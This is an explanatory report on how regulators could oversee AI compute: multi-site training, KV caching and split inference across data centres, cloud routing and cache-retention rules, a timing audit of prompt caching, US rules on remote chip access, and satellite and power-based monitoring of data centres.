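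Overseers of multi-site training have only a few companies to watch, about a dozen according to an estimate reported by Transformer. Satellites and public records can help find these companies' buildings, but learning what happens inside is harder. In its reports, Google confirms that it combines data centres but doesn't specify which ones it used for a given model, for how long or at what cost.

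When many small owners supply the machines, the overseer may not know who is taking part. INTELLECT-1's list of contributors includes well-known companies such as Hugging Face alongside people identified only by online names. The number of participants in Covenant-72B is uncertain because the count comes from blockchain registrations, which can pass from one person to another. Each site also has too few machines to stand out. So far this has mattered little for rules about the most powerful models, since Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of the EU's computation threshold.

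The Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2 training runs were partly centralised. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their work through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a validator decided which contributions to use. INTELLECT-2 depended on Prime Intellect's relay servers and training cluster. An authority could therefore have approached a named organisation in either case.

The method used for INTELLECT-2 could also complicate oversight of large companies. A company could generate answers at many sites and train the model at one. Most of the computation would then look like ordinary inference and would need no fast links between the sites. In a private run with INTELLECT-2's ratio of inference to training, an inspector who counted only the machines doing the training would miss more than four-fifths of the operations that count towards the EU threshold.

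## Measurements of caching and split inference

In INTELLECT-2, each contributor ran the whole model and returned complete answers. Large commercial services often divide the work on a single answer between two groups of machines, and they skip much of that work by reusing results from earlier requests. Engineers have measured both practices closely, mainly because they save money. There is less evidence on dividing the work between data centres, and most of it comes from calculations and prototypes.

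### What a cache holds

In an ordinary attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens to determine which matter, and mixes their values accordingly. A token's key and value depend on the text before it but not on anything after it, so they never change, and the KV cache stores them.

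This also makes prefix caching possible. If two requests begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, so the service can compute them for the first request and reuse them for the second. If the first word differs, the service can't reuse anything. Shared beginnings are common because a service puts the same instructions before every user's text and chat programs resend the whole conversation with each new message.

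Masood, Gaur and Jayasena (2026), in *RAPID-Serve*, give the size of a cache in bytes as

2 × *L* × *S* × *H* × *D* × *E*

where *L* is the number of layers, *S* the number of tokens, *H* the number of key-value heads in a layer (each produces its own keys and values), *D* the length of each key or value, and *E* the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one token takes

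2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or 0.33 megabytes, about 80,000 times as much as the text itself. A prompt of 32,768 tokens takes 10.7 gigabytes. Sending that to another machine takes 3.4 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and 0.2 seconds at 400.

Hybrid models store far less because most of their layers keep only a fixed-size summary, or only the most recent text, instead of a growing list of keys and values. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 layers with fixed-size summaries and 24 that store data for every token. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), those 24 layers need about 27 kilobytes per token, a twelfth of Llama's figure. The summaries add about 54 megabytes on each of eight GPUs. A prompt of 32,768 tokens therefore takes about 1.3 gigabytes, an eighth as much as in Llama, although Kimi K3 has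 40 times as many parameters.

The drawback is that a summary changes with every token and can't be reversed, so the software has to save copies at intervals. If a request departs from the stored text between two copies, the software must reprocess everything since the earlier copy.

### One request, step by step

*DualPath* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes how a service handles requests from coding agents, programs in which a model works on software over many turns. In traces of such work, an agent called the model 157 times on average. Each time, it resent the text so far, about 32,700 tokens, and added 429 new tokens, such as the output of a program it had just run.

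Suppose Llama 3.1 70B receives a request of that size. A scheduler picks one machine for prefill and another for decode, depending on how busy they are. The software finds the longest stored text that matches the beginning of the prompt, which here is everything except the 429 new tokens. The prefill machine loads the stored keys and values, more than 10 gigabytes, and computes those for the new tokens layer by layer. It passes the complete cache to the decode machine, which writes the answer and saves the new keys and values for the agent's next turn.

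Most of the delay comes from moving data. Eight H100s at half their peak speed could process the 429 tokens in about 25 milliseconds, but loading the cache over a 400-gigabit storage link takes more than 200 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues noticed that the prefill machines' storage links were full while the decode machines' were mostly idle, so they had the decode machines load caches too and pass them on over the cluster's internal network. This nearly doubled throughput.

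Services often spread caches over the memory and disks of many machines. Xiang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShadowServe* that this saves time only if fetching a cache is faster than computing it again. Processing all 32,768 tokens would take the eight H100s about 1.5 seconds, so fetching the 10.7-gigabyte cache saves time only above roughly 57 gigabits per second. This is consistent with Xiang and colleagues' report that delays in Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, rose sharply when links fell below 100 gigabits per second. Compressing the caches makes slower links usable.

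### Why operators separate the phases

During decode, the chips read every parameter from memory to produce one token for one user. They do about two operations with each two-byte parameter, or about one operation per byte. In the prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, they use each parameter for all 1,000 tokens, so they do about 1,000 operations per byte. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The speed of prefill therefore depends on how fast the chip calculates, and the speed of decode depends on how fast it reads memory. A chip serving many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them, but it still has to read each user's own cache.

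Masood and colleagues at the chip designer AMD tested this with one matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 70B. They ran it with large inputs, as in prefill, and small ones, as in decode, while switching off some of the GPU's computing units. The prefill version slowed down as they switched off more units. The decode version ran about as fast with half the units as with all of them.

When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, a long prompt can delay every answer in progress. Masood and colleagues cite cases where the interval between tokens grew 2 to 30 times longer. Using separate machines avoids this and lets the operator choose different hardware for each phase. *MOONCAKE* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes separate prefill and decode clusters for Kimi, and *ARK* (2026) calls the arrangement common practice.

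Masood and colleagues tested separating prefill and decode on one machine with eight GPUs, four for each phase, and found that moving the caches nearly doubled the average wait for the first token. The prefill GPUs' memory was also partly unused. AMD has an interest in the comparison because its alternative runs both phases side by side on the same GPU. These drawbacks mainly affect small installations, since the largest services have enough machines to keep both groups busy.

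### Prefill in another data centre

Prefill and decode machines usually share one fast network because the caches are so large. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a study that Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University published in April, examined whether they could be in different data centres. Its central measure is the cache output rate:

cache output rate = cache size / prefill time

If the link's bandwidth is below this rate, the prefill machines produce caches faster than they can send them. The table shows the rate, in gigabits per second, that the study measured for six models, each on eight H200 GPUs.

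| Model | Attention | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Dense | 32.9 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Dense | 22.4 | 33.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 6.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Hybrid | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

In the "dense" models, every layer keeps keys and values for the whole text. At 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second, while three of the four hybrids produce less than 5. Cache size is only part of the reason, because a model that takes longer over its prefill also has a lower rate. This helps to explain the figures for Ring-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters. Faster chips raise the rate because they produce the same cache in less time, so they need a faster link.

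In the case study, the researchers sent long prompts to a cluster of 32 H200s. A second cluster of 64 H20s handled the short prompts and generated all the answers. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, has fast memory but calculates much more slowly than the H200. The two clusters shared a link of about 100 gigabits per second and served an internal hybrid model with a trillion parameters. Prompts averaged 27,000 tokens, not counting cached text, and every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

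The best arrangement was to send prompts with more than 19,400 uncached tokens, about half of all prompts, to the H200s. The system could then handle 3.24 requests per second, 54 percent more than the 2.11 handled by 96 H20s in a single cluster. The average wait for the first token fell from 4.4 seconds to 2.2. The transfers needed only 13 of the link's 100 gigabits per second. Sending every prompt to the H200s improved throughput by just 16 percent.

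Much of the 54 percent gain comes from using better chips. The study puts the gain at equal cost at about 15 percent, which is still attractive for a large service but leaves less room for error. The researchers measured how long each phase took on real hardware, then used a formula to calculate the throughput of the whole system. The formula assumes that requests arrive evenly, although the study identifies sudden bursts as one of the main practical problems.

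The study describes long-distance transfers as unrealistic for dense models, but whether they are depends on who owns the network. By the study's figures, 512 H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 would send out 3.8 terabits per second. The link Internet2 describes between two data centres 300 kilometres apart could carry 15 times that. A company with private fibre could separate the phases even with a dense model, if using its chips better were worth the bandwidth.

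Two sites, possibly in different countries, would then produce a single answer. In the case study, the prompts that went to the H200s averaged 44,000 uncached tokens, so the first site would process about 98 percent of the tokens. An inspector at the second site would see complete answers leaving and could easily conclude that the computation had happened there. At the first site, an inspector would see prompts arrive and caches leave, but no answers. The caches also contain information derived from the user's text, so it matters which country receives them.

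### Moving the cache or moving the request

A long agent session can involve much larger transfers than a single prompt. In *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (October 2026), Yoon and Yu studied what happens when the scheduler gives the next turn to a decode machine that doesn't hold the session's cache. The turn "migrates", and the whole cache has to move, including the part for text the model processed hours earlier.

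In the coding sessions Yoon and Yu used, the median context was 66,700 tokens, of which only 1,100 were new. With Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a context of that length is about 21.9 gigabytes. They assumed four GPUs, each with half of a 400-gigabit-per-second link, and a combined transfer rate of about 90 gigabytes per second in practice. At that rate, the transfer takes 243 milliseconds, while the prefill takes 176. Since the two can overlap, the transfer adds 67 milliseconds to the user's wait.

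How often this happens depends on the scheduler. Some services send each turn to whichever decode machine is least busy. Yoon and Yu cite a test with coding agents in which about half the cache data on the decode machines had come from the prefill machines. Keeping each session on one machine helps a lot, but in their model the cache was still missing from that machine for 7.6 percent of turns.

Yoon and Yu simulated transfers within one data centre, using prefill times measured on H100s. Sending the same cache between sites would take 1.7 seconds over the 100-gigabit link from Moonshot's case study. For a text of the same length, Kimi K3's cache is about 2.2 gigabytes and would take 0.18 seconds to send, about as long as the prefill in Yoon and Yu's example. A session could then move between sites from one turn to the next without much delay for the user. The design in *Prefill-as-a-Service*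 allows such transfers when there is spare bandwidth.

A service can also leave the cache where it is and send the request there. *KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives every region an index of which machines hold which caches. Sending a request to another continent adds roughly 100 milliseconds each way, while prefill takes about a tenth of a millisecond per token, so a stored text has to be at least one or two thousand tokens long for the trip to save time. The scheduler also checks how busy each machine is, because a machine holding a popular cache would otherwise receive too many requests.

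To estimate how much sharing across regions could help, Ling and colleagues replayed WildChat, a collection of nearly a million conversations with ChatGPT, as if eight regions had served them. Between 6.6 and 21.2 percent of the reusable beginnings existed only in another region when a request arrived. Their prototype ran on 14 machines on three continents and cut the longest waits substantially. This is evidence that sharing across regions can work, but they report that reuse today is largely confined to single clusters.

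### Counting tokens and counting operations

Caching within a service, by contrast, is routine and saves a lot of computation. The most detailed public record is *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which draws on about eight months of logs from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers one engineer's work over ten weeks. The serving-software project vLLM (2026) published figures for agent sessions with a median of 43 turns. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers more than 121 million model calls, most of them from ordinary chat, and *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code with a model run on a company's own servers.

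| Workload | Input tokens read from cache | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 27% | *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* |
| Three kinds of agent | 50–80% | *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* |
| Coding agent, company's own servers | 86.4% | *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* |
| Coding agent, one engineer | 95.1% | Vartziotis and colleagues |
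| Coding agents, 43 developers | 95.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Agent sessions | Over 96% | vLLM |
| Coding agent, company using Claude Code | 99.3% | *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* |

The figures for Claude Code and Codex come from the token counts that providers report to customers. Vartziotis and colleagues note that these are billing categories and don't show what the hardware did. The figure of 86.4 percent is stronger evidence because it comes from the serving software's counters. The chat figure is a reason not to assume that all services look like coding agents.

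The number of tokens a service handles therefore says little about how many operations its chips perform. Take a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 90 percent of it cached, and an answer of 500 tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, processing everything would take

2 × 70 × 10^9 × 10,500 ≈ 1.5 × 10^15

operations. With the cache, the chips process only 1,000 tokens of the prompt and the 500 of the answer:

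2 × 70 × 10^9 × 1,500 ≈ 2.1 × 10^14.

That is a seventh as much. An inspector who knew only the number of tokens might believe the chips had done 1.5 × 10^15 operations of inference, when six-sevenths of that work never took place and the chips could have spent the time on training.

An inspector can't correct for this with a fixed discount, because the new tokens still have to attend to the cached ones. In the example, that extra work narrows the gap only slightly, from a factor of 7 to about 6.5. But the median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs had 119,000 cached tokens. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, attending to that much text takes about twice as many operations per new token as the rest of the model.

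The saving also depends on how quickly the user replies. Services delete caches that nobody has used for a while, and Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses came after the user had paused to read, think or type. Reprocessing old text after these misses took 3.8 times as many tokens as processing new text.

Power consumption is not an easy substitute, because reading memory takes energy without adding much arithmetic, and a meter on the building can't separate the energy used for each. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy for their engineer's ten weeks with EcoLogits, an existing tool that bases its estimate on the length of the output, and got about 10 kilowatt-hours. Their own method, which includes the energy for reading cached text from memory, gave about 250, or 37 with the cached text left out. Nobody has checked either method against measured energy use for such long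 texts, so the true figure could be far from either method's estimate.

An overseer could estimate computation much better from separate counts of new, cached and generated tokens, along with the length of the context. Providers already record most of this for billing. These counts would also help in applying the EU's threshold, because the Commission counts the computation used to generate non-public training data. If a developer produced such data with coding agents like those in Zhu and colleagues' logs, an overseer who treated every token as newly processed would count 22 times as many tokens as the model actually processed. The counts would still come from the developer, and anyone who reran a request to check them would need to know what had been in the cache.

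### Heavy traffic without training

Cache traffic can also mislead an overseer who watches the links between sites. In Moonshot's case study, 32 GPUs sent out 13 gigabits per second, while Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. With 512 GPUs, Ring-2.5-1T would produce about 170 gigabits of cache per second, and a dense model would produce over 20 times more. An overseer who treated heavy traffic as a sign of training would flag a chat service and could miss a real training run.

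The direction of the traffic is more informative. Caches mostly flow one way, from prefill to decode, and their volume rises and falls with user demand. Sites that train together have to exchange updates in both directions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a related idea, a network that would let data pass only forward between machines holding successive layers of a model. This would permit inference but block the backward pass of training. It would probably need specially designed network equipment, and according to the study, it is unclear how easily an operator could fool it. The direction of traffic between sites would also be a less reliable sign if a service moved agent sessions back and forth.

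Running prefill and decode at separate sites also complicates proposals to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device to do this and focuses on sites that exchange requests and answers with customers. It assumes that outgoing traffic is at least roughly as large as incoming traffic. A site that only did decode would not fit this assumption, because it would receive gigabytes of cache for each long prompt and send out a few kilobytes of text.

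## Service documents and audits on where data is processed and cached

Someone who types a question into an AI service can't see which machine answers it, or in which country. Outsiders depend on what the provider publishes, the records it gives its customers, and indirect signs such as response times. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a useful case because it publishes rules for how its Bedrock service moves requests between data centres. Bedrock sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers.

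Location matters partly because of data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that sends personal data out of Europe needs a legal basis for the transfer. This can be a European Commission decision that the destination country's protection is adequate, or safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Prompts often contain personal data. The transfer rules apply if a hospital's prompt moves from Frankfurt to Virginia, but not if it moves to Stockholm. Governments also have reason to care about location because a company that American export law bars from buying an advanced chip can sometimes rent one abroad.

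### How Amazon routes requests

AWS groups its data centres into Regions, such as Frankfurt or Ohio. A customer sends each request to a source Region, and with "cross-Region inference" AWS can pass it to another Region that has free capacity. AWS's documentation is mostly undated and changes often, so this section describes the rules as of late 2026 unless it gives another date.

The customer controls where requests can be processed by choosing an inference profile, which is a model plus a list of permitted Regions. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes profiles that keep requests within an area such as the United States or the EU. In its example, a request sent to northern Virginia can run there, in Ohio or in Oregon. EU profiles send requests only to destinations inside the EU, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe*, a repost of an AWS guide from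 June 2026.

In September 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* announced a profile without these limits. AWS says global profiles save about 10 percent, which gives customers a financial reason to use them if they have no legal need to control where their requests are processed.

AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns customers not to rely on the geographic prefix in a profile's name, because the destinations can differ between source Regions. A customer with legal duties therefore has to check the list of destinations for every Region it uses. The list for a geographic profile never changes after AWS creates the profile, according to AWS's page for Switzerland and Austria, while global profiles gain destinations as AWS opens new Regions. A global profile may therefore send a customer's data to a country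 where AWS had no data centre when the customer signed up.

Customers also can't remove one country from a geographic profile. If a company's security policy blocks any of the profile's destinations, cross-Region inference stops working properly. The company can instead call a model in a single Region, where AWS offers that, but it loses the extra capacity.

AWS promises to store data only in the source Region, but it warns that prompts and answers may leave that Region during processing. Its service terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also let some AI services choose "the optimal AWS Region to process your Content". A customer using the Frankfurt Region who remembers only the storage promise could easily assume, wrongly, that their text always stays there.

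These documents create obligations but can't show where a particular request went, so a customer has to check its logs. The Japanese developer Classmethod tested one Bedrock feature and found a field called "inferenceRegion" in the logs. This field can help reveal an honest mistake, such as a developer choosing a global profile by accident, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest provider because AWS writes the log.

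### How long caches last

A KV cache keeps information derived from a user's text after the answer is sent. In October 2025, Bedrock kept prompt caches for a fixed five minutes, while Anthropic's own service kept them for five minutes by default and offered an hour as an option, according to a comparison by the software project Spring (2025). AWS added the one-hour option for three Claude models in January 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock now supports 1-hour duration for prompt caching* (2026).

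Spring gives the same approximate prices for both services. Writing text to the cache costs 25 percent more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs 90 percent less. Sending the same text twice therefore costs 1.25 + 0.10 = 1.35 times the ordinary price of sending it once, compared with 2 times without caching. Caching saves money from the first reuse, so most customers with long, repeated prompts have good reason to use it.

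The location of the cache is less clear. AWS lets customers combine caching with cross-Region inference, but warns that routing at busy times may lead to more cache writes. This is probably because a cache stays in the Region where it was built. If AWS sends the next message of a conversation to a different Region, the machines there have to build a new cache. One conversation could then leave caches in several countries for up to an hour.

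That would be hard to reconcile with the promise to store data only in the source Region, unless AWS doesn't count a temporary cache as stored data. A data-protection authority might not accept that interpretation. For a European customer, this matters most with a global profile, because an EU profile would keep the extra caches in the EU.

### Testing for caches from outside

A service that caches prompts responds faster when it has already processed the beginning of a prompt, and outsiders can measure the difference. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this difference to test whether services cached prompts and whether customers shared the caches. If customers share a cache, someone could send a guess at another customer's prompt and learn from a fast response that the guess was right.

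The test needs two accounts. The first sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times, to get it into the cache. The second sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measures the time until the first token of the answer. For comparison, the researchers time prompts made of new random letters. Nobody else would have sent the same 4,750 letters by chance, so a faster response to the prompt that shares them points to a cache that both accounts use.

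One fast response proves little, since networks and servers vary. Gu and colleagues collected 250 times of each kind and compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any time limit, the test takes the share of responses that arrived within it, separately for the repeated and the new prompts. The largest difference between these shares is *D*. If 80 percent of the repeated prompts but only 10 percent of the new ones got a response within 0.3 seconds, *D* would be at least 0.7. With samples of this size, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is approximately

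*p* ≈ e^(−250 × *D*²)

Gu and colleagues counted a result as positive only if *p* was below 10^−8, and they used an even lower threshold when they ran several tests on the same service. This required a *D* of at least 0.27 and made a false alarm very unlikely.

An audit run from California in September and early October 2024 covered 17 providers and found prompt caching at eight. The first test used two identical prompts from one account. Later tests changed the ending of the prompt, then used two accounts in the same organisation, and finally accounts in different organisations. At seven of the eight providers, unrelated customers shared a cache.

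| Result in autumn 2024 | Services |
|---|---|
| Cache shared between unrelated customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate; one embedding model at both OpenAI and Microsoft Azure |
| Cache shared only within an organisation | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together; Azure's GPT-4o mini |

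(An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers that software can use for search.)

The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, which is a good sign that the timing test works. Its main weakness is that it can miss caching. It found none at DeepSeek, even though the company openly cached prompts and reported the number of cached tokens with each response. A provider could also hide its caching by delaying fast responses, and would still save chip time. The test can therefore provide strong evidence that a provider caches prompts, but little evidence that it doesn't.

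Gu and colleagues told the providers their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The table therefore describes autumn 2024 and is a poor guide to what these companies do now. Repeating the audit would be cheap, because even the longest tests of chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each.

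The privacy risk was also limited. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct another user's prompt piece by piece because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating the measurement didn't help much, since sending a guess also caches it.

### What timing shows about location

A shared cache shows that two requests reached the same store of data, but not which country it is in. The audit gave some hints about the machines behind a service. It detected caching in most services after one repetition, but only after 25 for the embedding model at OpenAI and Azure. Gu and colleagues suggest that these requests may have gone at random to several servers with separate caches.

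OpenAI's embedding model also returned numbers that differed by about 0.0001 or less when given identical text. Gu and colleagues think the service may have stored its cache at lower precision, and that some responses may have come from a different model of GPU. Outsiders can thus sometimes tell that a service is using more than one kind of machine.

Response times can rule out some distances. Light in fibre takes about 10 microseconds to travel one kilometre and back, so a response that arrives within 20 milliseconds can't have come from more than 2,000 kilometres away. But a model usually takes longer than 20 milliseconds just to process a long prompt, and a response after half a second could come from a distant machine or a busy one nearby.

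### One request from Munich

Suppose a doctor in Munich uses an app that drafts letters to patients. The app uses Bedrock with Frankfurt as its source Region and an EU profile. The doctor enters notes, and the app sends them to Frankfurt. The machines there are busy, so AWS forwards the request over its own encrypted network to another EU Region, say Stockholm. The machines in Stockholm process the prompt, generate the letter and send it back through Frankfurt. They may also cache the notes for five minutes or an hour.

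| Fact | Doctor | App developer | AWS | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request went to Frankfurt first | Only if the developer discloses it | Yes | Yes | On request |
| Regions where it could run | Only if the developer discloses them | Yes, by looking up the profile | Yes | Yes, once it knows the profile |
| It ran in Stockholm | No | Yes, if the log records it | Yes | On request, from the logs |
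| How much text came from a cache | No | Yes, from the token counts | Yes | On request |
| Where the cache is, and for how long | No | The chosen duration, but not the place | Yes | On request |
| Which building and chips did the work | No | No | Yes | On request or by inspection |

The doctor knows the least about where the notes are processed and cached, even though it is the doctor's patients who have the most to lose. A European data-protection authority can demand records and enter premises, but it needs to know where to look. Inspectors who went to Frankfurt would find machines that never ran the model on the doctor's notes. They would need AWS's records to find the right site, and the cache would be gone by the time they got there.

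With a global profile, the notes could have gone to another continent and the letter would have looked the same. Even an accurate log might be incomplete if a provider ran prefill in one data centre and decode in another, because a field that holds only one Region can't record both.

### Renting chips in other countries

Data-protection authorities want to know where text was sent, while American export officials are more concerned with who is using the chips. Their rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies can rent the same chips in other countries. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*.

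Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argued that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the power to require a licence for such use, according to a December statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025). The bill would grant that power. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to eeNews Europe, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In June, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

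The Bureau then acted without waiting for a new law. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and regulates the chips, not the rental itself. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A separate part requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It includes an exemption for American companies, which depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to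 AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Executive Order 14110. At half their peak speed, they would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

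The rule also avoids the order's weakness about buildings, because it groups sites by what they do together, while the order relied on their locations and the speed of their links. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts together "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that trained one model over slow links would probably count, and so might a service that balances requests between regions. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider serving the affected customers on separate machines.

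A limit on processing performance works best for customers who rent whole machines. It is harder to apply to a company that pays by the token, because its requests may run on different chips each time and caching makes token counts a poor substitute for measuring performance.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is never exported. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American data centres provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The Center attributes most of that share to the Chinese company ByteDance, which by its estimate will rent computing power equivalent to 60,000 of NVIDIA's best Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, which is very wide given that the machines are in the United States and belong to American cloud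 companies. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Rogelberg also cites, Chinese companies probably still prefer to rent in third countries because the American government can gather intelligence more easily in the United States.

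## Tests of monitoring from outside a data centre

Estimates of ByteDance's rented computing power vary widely because outsiders rarely know who is using a data centre, or for what. They can still look at the building from above, measure the power it draws, record the volume and timing of its network traffic, or ask a cloud company for its usage records. Researchers have studied all four kinds of evidence, but mostly on their own machines or in simulations, and almost always at a single site.

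### Satellite images and power supply

Large AI data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above because their chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation as features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports or company announcements, then uses satellite images and permits to work out the details.

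The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's power, since it has to remove the heat from the computers:

computer power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model put the towers' total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI calculates that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The number of chips is then estimated from the power and the likely type of chip.

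The method only works if the analyst recognises the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each building can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

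On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The group works mostly from public sources, so governments with their own satellites could presumably do better. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site, because companies keep their rental deals secret, and it misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

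*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of many such methods as high, medium or low, assuming that a rich and determined state may try to cheat. It rates satellite images high but warns that they probably can't distinguish AI data centres from others. Inspectors could still use them to decide where to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this with nuclear sites, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Well-hidden sites would be hard to find even with infrared images, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges.

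Dividing the work among smaller sites weakens this evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. At about 1 megawatt, a site's power use no longer distinguishes it from other buildings. By the figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the company with 40,000 H100s at each of three sites would need about 52 megawatts per site. A satellite could detect each one, but a public database like Epoch AI's might miss all three. A single 156-megawatt site would be much more likely to attract attention.

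Even a 10-megawatt site can run about 7,700 H100s, which at half their peak speed would take a month to reach the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 operations. By contrast, each of INTELLECT-1's eight-GPU servers needed about 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of what satellites can reliably detect.

Images also don't show which sites work together. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding buildings. It says a search for undeclared data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Tracking would have to begin with an incomplete list. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace only about three-quarters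 of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company.

### Power draw over time

Images can show how much computing a site could do, while changes in its power draw give some idea of what it is doing. In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute together and then slow down together to exchange gradients, so the site's power draw rises and falls with every step, often about once a second. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the swings reached tens of megawatts.

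Inference draws power less regularly than training because it follows users' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites one set of measurements in which power peaked at about 97 percent of the rated maximum in training and 79 percent in inference. Hourly figures don't show the rhythm of training, though. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks like a steady industrial load at that resolution.

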